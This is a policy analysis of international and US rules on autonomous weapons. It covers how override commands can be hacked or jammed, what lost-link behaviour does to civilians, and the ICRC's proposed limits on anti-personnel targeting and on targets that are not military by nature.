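The CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, which Digital Watch includes in its history of the talks. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire new weapons in this area should consider physical security, other safeguards including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups acquiring the weapons. Spoofing means sending false signals or data that the receiver takes for genuine, so it would include a forged stop command.

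The principle is only a legally non-binding recommendation that states consider these matters. A government could consider cybersecurity, decide that good protection costs too much, and still have followed the principle. The principle also doesn't distinguish between protecting the weapon from an enemy and protecting the owner's ability to stop the weapon.

The December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS has no cybersecurity clause. Its deactivation clause does not specify who must be able to deactivate a weapon, so, read literally, a weapon that an enemy could also switch off would comply. The clause on mission parameters restricts only changes that the system makes without human intervention, so it would not obviously prevent a human hacker from changing the target profile.

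Some of the general clauses could partly fill the gap. The text calls for testing that includes realistic simulations of how the weapons will be used, and a realistic simulation would include a hostile intruder. It also prohibits using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited, which might cover a weapon that its owner knows an enemy can take over.

The available record of the 2026 session does not show that delegations added a cybersecurity clause, though they may have added one. According to the UN transcript, none of the main changes the chair described in the 3 September draft concerned cybersecurity. Armenia regretted that the draft did not address transfers of the weapons or their possible diversion, so part of the other half of principle (f) was missing too. The following week, the chair told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the adopted report contained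 "a broad range of risk mitigation measures", but did not list them or mention hacking, according to the UN transcript of that meeting. Even if the measures include a short clause on security, it attracted much less attention than the dispute over human control.

The omission is defensible for hostile takeover, since every military already wants to keep enemies out of its weapons and doesn't need a treaty to tell it to. But militaries have a weaker incentive to make sure that a rightful stop command always works, particularly if doing so adds cost or gives an enemy another way to break in. The US Navy had strong reasons to keep control of its nuclear weapons, yet it resisted locks on them for thirty years.

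American policy is more specific. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in hardware and software. What counts as appropriate depends on the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by unauthorised people. The directive applies from design to use and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically (text annotated by Scharre, 2023), so an anti-tamper requirement can apply even if a person chooses the target.

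An intruder who disabled the stop function could turn what the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls a human-supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, without changing how it finds or hits targets. The directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons is therefore only as sound as the protection of the stop function.

The department also has an anti-tamper policy, Directive 5200.47E. Its main purpose is to protect critical technology in American weapons that an enemy might capture or a foreign customer might take apart. Engineers are supposed to prevent or delay attempts to copy the technology, find countermeasures to it or alter the weapon. This helps protect the override if it keeps an enemy from learning how the stop function works. But the policy centres on secrets that give the United States a military advantage. The stop function may not be one of them, so it could be poorly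 protected even in a munition whose target seeker is well protected.

### What auditors found

In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published its first broad review of cybersecurity in American weapons. The Defense Department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its current major weapons, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) reported that department testers routinely found that weapons still under development had vulnerabilities that could endanger the mission. The department had only recently made the problem a priority, although GAO and others had warned about it for decades.

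GAO found that testers using fairly simple tools took control of weapons and often went unnoticed. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. In another test, the operators did not suspect an attack when the team crashed their system, because it often crashed anyway. A supervisor who pressed the stop button and saw nothing happen might likewise blame an ordinary fault. GAO also found that one programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment, and that officials dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

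GAO did not name the weapons, so its findings do not show that any particular autonomous weapon had an insecure override. The findings are also eight years old. But the tests covered only part of what a capable enemy might try, so they were more likely to miss weaknesses than to exaggerate them.

Three years later, GAO (2021) found that the department was doing more cyber testing, but that programmes did not always put cybersecurity requirements into their contracts. Some contracts had none when they were awarded and gained only vague ones later. Contractors have to deliver only what the contract specifies. If a contract requires a drone that an operator can stop, but does not require it to reject forged commands, the manufacturer can deliver one that accepts them and still be paid.

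Diplomats have begun to pay attention to procurement. At a UNODA-listed side event during the March 2026 Geneva talks, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described procurement as the stage when militaries specify how people and machines will interact and check that a system meets its requirements. A treaty clause on overrides would make little difference unless it covered procurement contracts.

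GAO's recent work is better evidence of the pressure on testing than of how secure the weapons now are. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, GAO still listed weak cybersecurity practices among the department's unresolved problems, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Warns DoD Readiness at Risk Due to Acquisition, Cybersecurity Issues*. By July 2026 the department had implemented 17 of the 79 recommendations GAO had prioritised in May 2025. GAO (2026) reports that 53 remained after additions and removals. The three areas it singled out for urgent attention were military readiness, buying and modernising weapons, and financial management. Cybersecurity was not one of them, which may mean that GAO saw progress or only that other problems looked more pressing.

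The Pentagon's independent testing office helps reveal such weaknesses before troops receive a weapon, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. In a report of 30 June 2026, GAO found that the drive to field weapons faster risked outpacing the office's oversight, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). If nobody tries to forge a drone's stop command before it reaches the front, an enemy may be the first to find any weakness in it.

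## What happens to the override when the link is jammed or lost?

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so the receiver cannot pick it out. An officer who sees civilians near a target can press the stop button, but a jammed munition never receives the command. A link can also fail without enemy action, for example when a hill blocks the signal, a relay aircraft runs low on fuel or friendly forces jam the same frequency.

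The danger depends on how much of the attack needs the link. If a pilot steers a drone by video all the way to the target, jamming usually ends the attack along with the override. But jamming removes only the override if software on the drone can finish the attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon. Jamming also cuts a munition off from that software if it runs on a distant server, but a munition with the software on board can carry on alone.

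An army that loses many drones to jamming has a strong reason to let the drones' onboard software carry out more of the attack, and each such change weakens the remote override.

### How jamming pushed Ukraine towards autonomy

Nobody has published a reliable count of the drones that Ukraine has lost to jamming alone. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month. A Ukrainian official, Yuri Shchyhol, said Ukraine was losing 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or at most about 1,350 a month, according to Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023). His figure may be lower partly because it covers only reconnaissance drones. Both figures include drones that the Russians shot down.

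Estimates from 2025 mostly concern first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the drone. RUSI's Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who had volunteered with a Ukrainian drone team, wrote that June that 43 per cent of the team's flights hit the intended target, or 20 to 30 per cent counting aborted flights. The two accounts roughly agree, and in both, jamming was a major cause of failure, along with bad weather, faulty parts and pilots' mistakes.

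CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An army needs nearly seven drones for each hit at 15 per cent, and fewer than one and a half at 75 per cent. Testing drones with and without autonomous navigation against the same targets under the same jamming would give better evidence. But even if autonomy only doubled the hit rate from 15 to 30 per cent, it would halve the number of drones needed, so armies would still have an incentive to use it.

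The most common form of this autonomy is terminal guidance. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone into it if the link fails on the final approach. The military newsletter Trench Art reports that short-range FPV drones were the first to get this software on a large scale, starting in 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Ukrainian companies sell the software as an add-on for many kinds of drone, according to CSIS.

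According to a ministry account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's long-range strike drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures. Near the target, they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control, and software analyses live video to identify military equipment. This is still terminal guidance if a person has already chosen the particular object, but the drone is an autonomous weapon if it may attack whatever equipment it recognises.

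Several independent accounts confirm that Ukraine uses terminal guidance widely. Claims about its accuracy are less certain because they come largely from the ministry and from manufacturers, who want to sell it. There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics, recommends terminal guidance to keep drones effective under jamming but describes AI as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". Investors expect more use of AI, though. Ukrainian defence technology companies attracted about $129 million in 2025, and the largest investments went into AI and software. The institute thinks the true total is higher because companies keep some deals secret.

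Russia has also made its drones harder to jam, with help from China. In *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, urges Ukraine and its partners to invest in defences that physically destroy drones without relying on electronic warfare. If both sides relied more on shooting drones down and less on jamming, more operators would keep their links. But the drones would already have the software, which would still let one pilot attack more targets.

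### Keeping a person connected by cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies. The thread carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. These drones are much harder to detect or jam because they do not use radio signals, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, which describes a Ukrainian workshop that built and repaired them in November 2025. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a child appears.

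A drone controlled through a fibre cannot fly further than the fibre reaches, and the spool adds weight that could otherwise go to explosives or batteries. Fibre therefore suits a drone attacking a lorry several kilometres away much better than one crossing hundreds of kilometres of Russia. The fibre can also snag on a tree and break, so engineers must still decide what the drone does if that happens, just as they must for a jammed radio link.

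Even with a good connection, an override protects civilians only if the pilot wants to protect them. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian forces using fibre-optic drones and other weapons together with "human safari" tactics, in which pilots hunt individual people with drones. Russian pilots who attacked civilians around Kherson could see their victims. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that these drone attacks amounted to the crime against humanity of murder.

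### What a weapon does when nobody can reach it

Before launch, someone has to set how long a weapon waits before it treats the link as lost. If the wait is too short, the mission may end because a hill briefly blocks the signal, but too long a wait leaves the weapon searching for targets unsupervised. At cruising speed, the larger Switchblade munition would fly almost a kilometre during a 30-second wait.

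The weapon then follows its lost-link behaviour, which may combine several of the options below. For instance, it might circle for two minutes and then fly home.

| Lost-link behaviour | Who is at risk | What an enemy gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Anyone who has entered the area since the operator last looked | Little militarily, but dead civilians may discredit the weapon's owner |
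| Wait for the link to return | People below if the weapon runs out of power | Time, and an easier target to shoot down |
| Return to base | People along the route and the crew that receives an armed weapon | The attack stops, and the route may reveal the base |
| Land | Whoever finds it, including children | The attack stops, and the enemy may capture the weapon |
| Self-destruct | People under the explosion or debris | The weapon is gone for the price of some jamming |

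If a weapon continues after losing its link, the risk depends on what it still has to do. A drone that completes its dive at a tank the pilot chose five seconds earlier is carrying out a recent human decision, although somebody may still run into the street during those five seconds. The risk is much greater with a munition that keeps searching a district for another half-hour, because it will make new choices that nobody can review.

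The best choice among the other options depends on where the weapon is. Self-destruction is fairly safe over open sea but dangerous over a crowded market. Returning makes sense for an expensive drone that can land, but many small munitions cannot land safely with a live warhead. A force that fears the weapon will be captured will prefer destroying it to landing it, even if landing would be safer for civilians below.

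Iran's 2011 capture of an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth surveillance drone, is the best-known example of what an enemy can gain from a lost aircraft. That December, Iranian television showed one that looked almost intact. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of the aircraft and brought it down. American officials acknowledged losing a drone, but blamed a malfunction and said they saw no sign of hostile action.

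Neither government has published evidence that settles the matter. The aircraft's good condition somewhat supports the Iranian account, since a drone that malfunctioned might have broken up on impact. But the Iranians had draped banners over its underside, where damage from a rough landing would show. Each side also had a motive to prefer its own version. Iran wanted to display its skill, and the United States did not want to admit that an enemy could seize its drones. On both accounts, the operators lost control and the aircraft did not return.

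### A weapon loses contact and civilians arrive

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at 10:00 to search an industrial estate for military lorries until 10:40. Surveillance has shown no civilians there all morning. At 10:12 jamming cuts the link. At 10:20 families fleeing shelling elsewhere reach the estate on foot, and at 10:25 the munition detects a lorry beside them.

If the munition is programmed to continue when it loses the link, it attacks based on a judgement the commander made 25 minutes earlier. If it circles without attacking, the families are safe for the moment, and an operator can look again if the link returns. If it flies home, the lorry escapes. If it destroys itself after two minutes without contact, it explodes at 10:14 over an empty estate, but if it had lost contact at 10:20, it would have exploded over the families.

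The commander may see the families through another drone's camera but be unable to call off the attack, despite having a duty to do so once it becomes unlawful. The legal question is then whether it was reasonable at 10:00 to launch a weapon that might become unreachable. If the enemy jams that district every day, the commander had good reason to expect to lose the link.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that civilians arrive during the 40-minute search, and a 50 per cent chance that the link is down when they do. The chance that civilians arrive while nobody can stop the munition is then 5 per cent. The commander could have reduced this to about 1.3 per cent by cutting the search to ten minutes, if civilians are equally likely to arrive at any time and the link is just as likely to be down. Making the munition stop searching soon after it lost contact would have removed most of the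 remaining risk, but would also have prevented many of the attacks.

However, losing the link and civilians arriving are probably not independent events, because heavy fighting brings jamming and also makes people flee. If the link were always down when civilians arrived, the risk in the 40-minute search would be the full 10 per cent. A commander who assessed the two dangers separately could underestimate that risk by half.

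### The American rule on lost communications

The United States once had an explicit rule for lost links, in the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Engineers had to design such weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the system would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

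Under this rule, a jammed drone could finish its attack on the tank its operator had chosen, but it could not look for another. The rule stopped a remotely controlled drone from becoming an autonomous weapon whenever somebody jammed it.

The Department of Defense's current *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the 2012 version's sentence about lost links, but other provisions preserve much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon must still leave the choice of targets to an operator, and a weapon with any mode intended to work autonomously normally needs approval from senior officials. That would include a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link. Senior officials could also approve exceptions under the 2012 version, so the practical change may be small. But the old sentence gave engineers one specific failure to design for, and testers could check whether they had done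 so.

Neither version has an equivalent rule for autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive relies instead on its limits on the time and area of an attack. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area was new. A weapon that cannot stay within both limits may continue only with an operator's input, so without a link it has to stop. While it stays within them, however, it may keep attacking without a link. In the industrial estate example, the munition would be within its limits at 10:25.

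The directive treats jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of "failure", and developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking. A developer could therefore argue that stopping after every lost link would make too many missions fail.

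The written rules for supervised weapons are stricter. The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. Failures include jamming, so operators should arguably still be able to stop a supervised weapon when its radio is jammed. This is easy on a crewed ship, but the 2023 version also allows networked defence by weapons with no people beside them. Scharre notes that the older requirement to keep people on site gave them physical control, so they could, for example, shut the weapon down after a malfunction. Operators of an unattended launcher may be able to stop it only through the link.

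Such defensive weapons must still meet ordinary testing requirements, but they are exempt from senior review if they target equipment and not people, so senior officials may never ask what they do when the link fails. For weapons that do need the review, the deputy secretary can waive it "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls a significant loophole. A commander would want such a waiver in a war with heavy jamming.

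Human Rights Watch also objects that the 2023 version dropped the words "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" from its requirement that weapons be robust. The newer wording may cover jamming better, however, because it refers to unauthorised people "interfering with the operation of the system", which would include an enemy who blocks the link without taking over the weapon.

The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could change all of this. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum also tells departments to ensure that, without prior approval, nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. Officials following that instruction might hesitate to let jamming switch a weapon off. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the current directive helps ensure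 that weapons stay within geographic limits and "allow for termination". He asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if a faster process reduced testing or human judgement.

### Should a weapon attack without a working link?

The argument for requiring a link is that an attack can become unlawful after launch. People move, soldiers surrender, and a lorry that carried shells in the morning may carry families in the afternoon. Limits on time and area reduce the number of such changes but provide no way to detect them. On this view, if the law obliges people to call off an attack that has become unlawful, they should not use a weapon that an enemy can prevent them from stopping.

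Israel would answer, as it did in Geneva, that people can exercise their judgement before launch. Existing practice partly supports this, since nobody can recall an artillery shell and armies have long used missiles that need no link after launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that current American policy also contains no general requirement for a human in the loop. A link can also endanger the operator, because an enemy may trace the operator's radio signals and attack.

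The comparison with a shell is a poor one for a munition that searches for 40 minutes, because its operators, unlike gunners, don't know where or when it will strike. Limits set before launch can make up for the loss of the link over open sea or in a roadless desert, but they are much weaker in a town.

Ukraine's FPV drones were useful even though most of them depended on a link. This weighs against a more serious objection, that a strict rule would let an enemy stop every attack by jamming. In early 2025 most of these drones needed their pilots until the end, and most failed to reach their targets. Watling and Reynolds nevertheless estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged and destroyed. Ukraine did lose drones, and probably soldiers, because of the dependence on a link.

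Under the 2012 American rule, a weapon that loses contact may finish an attack on a target that a person has already approved, but may not select another. Extending the rule to autonomous weapons used near civilians would be a reasonable compromise. Ukraine could keep most of the benefit of terminal guidance under it. Missile defence would need an exception, because a ship that stops defending itself when jammed may sink with its crew. The deactivation clause in the December 2025 rolling text contains neither the rule nor the exception.

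## Which targets would the proposals put off limits?

When nobody can stop a weapon in time, the safety of people nearby depends on what its users allowed it to attack. One proposed limit restates the existing ban on attacking civilians for autonomous weapons. A stricter one would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people directly, including enemy soldiers. The third would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, which are inherently military objects such as tanks and warships.

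The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS repeats existing law by prohibiting states from making civilians or civilian objects "the object of an attack by LAWS". In 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the sponsors of draft articles that likewise based their prohibitions on existing law. Such a clause changes nobody's obligations, because the law already forbids directing any weapon at civilians. It might still remind designers that the ban applies when they write software years before an attack. The clause does not cover wounded soldiers and army medics, who are not civilians, so their protection would depend on the text's general requirement to comply with IHL.

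### What a target profile is

The other two limits are easier to understand through the weapon's target profile, the conditions that make it fire. For a Phalanx, these include a fast approach towards the ship. The term comes largely from Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. Its *Target profiles* (2020) proposed using the concept to help define autonomous weapons and applying rules to the profiles. The group wanted diplomats to concentrate on the process by which a weapon applies force, because the equipment may be a gun, a drone or something not yet built.

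To make a target profile, someone first decides what the weapon should attack, such as military lorries. An engineer then chooses characteristics that a sensor can measure, such as length, outline and engine heat, and sets the values that count as a match. The weapon attacks anything that matches, even if it is not a military lorry. An anti-vehicle mine's profile is simply a certain weight pressing on it, which a tractor carrying farm workers can match as well as a troop carrier can.

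*Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari's post for the Lieber Institute, calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. The target profile largely determines that selection. A lawyer can examine the profile before launch and ask what it is supposed to represent, which is more practical than examining the machine's selection afterwards.

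### The wording the ICRC proposed

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the GGE to add two sentences to its draft report. A new paragraph 35 bis would prohibit "in all circumstances" the development and use of any weapon that is designed or used so that people's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers it. The ban would also cover any weapon with a target profile that "otherwise represents" people. A new 36(b) bis would add to the list of measures for human control: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature."

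The trigger wording in the ICRC's paper closely follows the 1997 mine ban, though the paper does not cite it. Under that treaty, an anti-personnel mine is one designed to explode at a person's "presence, proximity or contact" and that will injure, incapacitate or kill people. The parallel is sensible, since a sentry gun that fires at whoever approaches does much the same thing as a mine.

A mine, however, is set off only by someone close to it, while a drone could search for a face, a way of walking or the signal from a particular phone, and start its attack from kilometres away. The words "otherwise represents" would cover these target profiles. The ICRC's sentence also covers weapons "used" against people, so an army could not avoid it by buying an anti-tank munition and loading a new profile. The mine definition, by contrast, depends on design, which has led to long arguments about anti-vehicle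 mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off.

The ICRC's sentence in paragraph 35 bis covers fewer activities than the mine ban. It mentions only development and use, while the mine ban also forbids producing, stockpiling and transferring mines. A government could buy anti-personnel autonomous weapons abroad and stockpile them without clearly breaking the paragraph.

The two sentences would also have had different force. Switzerland's delegate described the group's "two-tier approach" as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others, according to the UN transcript of 3 September. Paragraph 35 bis would have been placed alongside the prohibitions, while the restriction to military objectives would have been one of the control measures, which some delegations regarded as optional.

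### How the restriction to military objects disappeared

The ICRC traces the restriction to the group's rolling text of May 2025. In December that text still said that states should keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

"Military objects" is not a standard legal term. The ICRC cites the clause as an earlier version of its own restriction to military objectives by nature. But a state could have argued that a civilian lorry becomes a military object once soldiers load it with shells. On that reading, the clause would have allowed everything IHL already allows.

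By July 2026 the draft no longer included the clause. It still called for limits on the types of target but did not specify which types, so a commander who limited a weapon to "people carrying rifles" would have complied. At the September session the ICRC asked delegates to restore the rule that targets must be military objectives by nature, according to the UN transcript. Israel's delegate instead wanted to turn the list of limits into examples or delete items from it.

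The deletion of another paragraph suggests that the anti-personnel ban had little chance. Under the December version of that paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The chair removed it on 3 September because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which implied a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Governments that objected to treaty language about making unlawful weapons were very unlikely to accept it for weapons they consider lawful.

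Neither of the ICRC's additions, a ban on targeting people and a restriction to military objects, seems to have reached the final report. According to the UN transcript, when In den Bosch presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee, the chair's summary mentioned prohibitions related to IHL but neither addition. The Spanish newspaper article *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* ("killer robots without red lines") (Morales, 2026) described the outcome as diluting control of the weapons. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, argues that states urgently need to "revisit" a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. They could do so in the drafting planned for 2027 and 2028, although the Review Conference set no specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva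 talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

### Why the ICRC wants people excluded as targets

The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violating IHL. The people at risk include civilians and also soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. These soldiers are hors de combat (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. The ICRC also refers to the prohibition of "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Using a weapon that cannot accept a surrender comes close to that in practice, even if no commander orders it.

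This premise would weaken if sensors became good at telling these people apart. Limiting autonomous weapons to places without civilians, such as the fenced strip between North and South Korea, could still endanger soldiers who surrender or defect. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border at Panmunjom while his former comrades shot at him. A South Korean gun set to fire at anyone coming across would have fired at him too.

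The ICRC's next premise is that the weapons would spread to policing. Military equipment does reach police forces; American police departments, for example, have received armoured vehicles from the army for decades. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. An officer can first shout a warning, wait, or arrest someone, whereas a gun that fires when a person matches a profile uses force without trying these alternatives.

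A CCW protocol would only partly address this danger, because the convention applies to armed conflict. A government could argue that the protocol did not cover a gun on a peacetime border, even if its text said "in all circumstances". The ban on development would matter more here, because police forces cannot buy weapons that have not been developed. The 1997 mine treaty avoided the problem by being separate from the CCW and applying in peacetime as well as in war.

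Finally, the ICRC warns, based on experience with other weapons, that states and armed groups may acquire or modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons in ways that make violations worse, and that criminals or terrorists may obtain them. A treaty would not directly restrain terrorists, but it could reduce the number of finished weapons available to steal or buy. It would do less to limit access to the software, because loitering munitions already carry models that detect people as well as vehicles, and a model designed to help a weapon avoid people can also be used to target them.

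### The bus that goes back to being a bus

The ICRC has a different argument for limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Under Additional Protocol I, an object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank does so by its nature, a hill by its location, a hotel the army is about to requisition by its purpose, and a school full of soldiers by its use. For the object to be a military objective, destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

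An object's use can change in minutes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel and then returns to exclusively civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout. By contrast, the characteristics of a tank that a sensor can measure are closely related to the reason the law allows the attack.

Suppose a town has 20 identical buses, and four of them are carrying soldiers when a munition arrives. A target profile for "bus" will match all 20, and if the munition attacks the first one it finds, there is an 80 per cent chance that the bus is civilian. A commander who knew this could not lawfully launch the weapon. The more likely danger is that a commander who saw soldiers board every bus in the morning launches it without knowing that they got off at noon.

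The restriction would still leave some errors. For example, a weapon could attack a tank in a museum, or one that its crew has wrecked and abandoned, although destroying either would offer no military advantage. The ICRC claims only that the risk is "significantly lower" with the targets the restriction permits, which is fair.

The military disadvantage is also smaller than it first appears. Armies do not need an autonomous weapon to hit a bridge or a headquarters in a hotel, because an officer can choose the target and send a missile to it. They would mainly lose the ability to send autonomous weapons to search for civilian types of vehicle in military use. That would be a real loss, because both armies in Ukraine make heavy use of vans, pick-up trucks and motorcycles.

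### The argument from human dignity

Some opponents of anti-personnel autonomous weapons would object even if the weapons never hit the wrong person. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that allowing machines to decide who lives and dies may be wrong in itself, because it treats the people they kill as objects. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued a year earlier that a decision to kill requires a human being to consider it. Panama's delegate spoke in September 2026 of a "dangerous moral red line", according to the UN transcript.

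The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2019 that campaigners for a ban should put dignity first, partly as a matter of strategy. Better sensors would weaken a case based on machines confusing civilians with soldiers, but not one based on dignity.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons do not violate their victims' dignity more than other weapons with the same effects. When a shell fired from 20 kilometres away kills a soldier, nobody has considered him as an individual either. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the gunners at least chose to attack a particular trench at a particular moment. But a commander who launches a loitering munition also makes a choice, to attack any soldier in a certain wood during the next half-hour. The disagreement is therefore about how specific the human decision has to be, and philosophers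 have not found an obvious threshold.

The dignity argument is also hard to reconcile with the exception for tanks. A tank usually has a crew of three or four, and an autonomous weapon that destroys it will probably kill them. The ICRC's wording permits this because the target profile represents a vehicle. That distinction makes sense as a way of reducing mistakes, but it does much less to protect the crew's dignity. Applied consistently, the dignity argument would also rule out autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles.

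### The case against further limits

Enemy combatants are lawful targets unless they are hors de combat. International humanitarian law allows a force to attack them while they are asleep, cooking or retreating, and it mostly leaves the choice of weapon to the attacker. Opponents of an anti-personnel ban find it arbitrary that the ban would protect soldiers on foot from autonomous weapons but not the same soldiers once they climbed into an armoured vehicle.

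According to the UN transcript, Israel told the September session that current IHL is enough to regulate any weapon with autonomous capabilities. Russia agrees. Several legal scholars have taken similar positions. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that a ban would be premature and that existing law could deal with unlawful uses. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued the same year that states should develop standards gradually from existing law. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines might one day obey the law better than soldiers do, because they don't act out of fear or revenge. If so, an early ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

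The State of Palestine proposed in 2023 that the GGE prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition also support such a ban. The ICRC has recommended it since 2021 and repeated the call on 25 August 2026, as The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Many other governments want a treaty but have not committed to this ban, so the number of states that support a treaty overstates support for the ban.

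The claim that existing law suffices is strongest where a commander can confine a weapon to a small area for a few minutes and watch what happens. It is weaker for a munition that searches a town, because the commander has to judge people who have not yet come into view. Forbidding the target profile altogether would spare commanders a judgement they are badly placed to make. Like any simple rule, it would also forbid some attacks that would otherwise be lawful.

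Some of those attacks would be defensive. A small garrison might want a gun that fires by itself at infantry who rush its perimeter at night, when the guards have only seconds to respond. In air defence, the restriction to military objectives by nature makes it unclear whether automatic weapons could fire at some small drones. A cruise missile is plainly military by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is a civilian object that its owner has turned into a weapon. Lawyers might disagree about whether that makes it military by nature or only by use. Drafters who want to keep automatic defences against small drones should settle this in the text.

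The United States exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review unless they target people. It thus accepts that targeting people carries a special risk, and responds with extra scrutiny instead of a prohibition.

### Four test cases

| Target or weapon | Existing ban on attacking civilians | Ban on targeting people | Only military objectives by nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed tank | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
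| Armoured ambulance | Forbidden | No added protection | Forbidden |
| Civilian lorry carrying ammunition | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Sentry gun that fires at soldiers by itself | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |

The tank is a permitted target under every test, so long as the target profile represents the tank. The anti-personnel ban would prohibit an autonomous weapon from targeting the crew once they climb out, even if they are still fighting.

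IHL protects an ambulance unless someone uses it for harmful acts outside its medical role, and even then the attacker must normally give a warning first. The proposed ban on targeting people would give ambulances no further protection, because they are vehicles. The proposed restriction to military objectives by nature would exclude ambulances in principle, but they could be hard to distinguish from military vehicles in practice. Several armies have built ambulances on the hull of the M113, an American troop carrier, and a target profile based on outline and engine heat could match both versions. A commander who knows that the enemy uses such ambulances would have to narrow the profile or use a different weapon.

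The restriction to military objectives by nature would make the most difference for a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. IHL allows an attack on the lorry, subject to proportionality and precautions. A pilot could still carry one out, but an autonomous weapon would not be allowed to. An army could exploit this by moving its shells in bread vans, which would protect the shells from autonomous weapons but put other bread vans in more danger of attacks by people. Armies already have reasons to disguise their supplies, and the rule would give them another.

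South Korea developed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, for its border with the North, and published accounts disagree about whether it could fire without a person's approval. If an operator must approve each shot, the gun is not an autonomous weapon and none of these limits applies. If it fires by itself, the anti-personnel ban clearly forbids it. The restriction to military objectives might not, because lawyers sometimes use "military objective" for combatants as well as objects, and could argue that a soldier is military by nature. The ICRC's examples are all objects, but the possible loophole is a good reason to adopt its anti-personnel ban as well as the restriction.

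### What the withdrawals from the mine ban suggest

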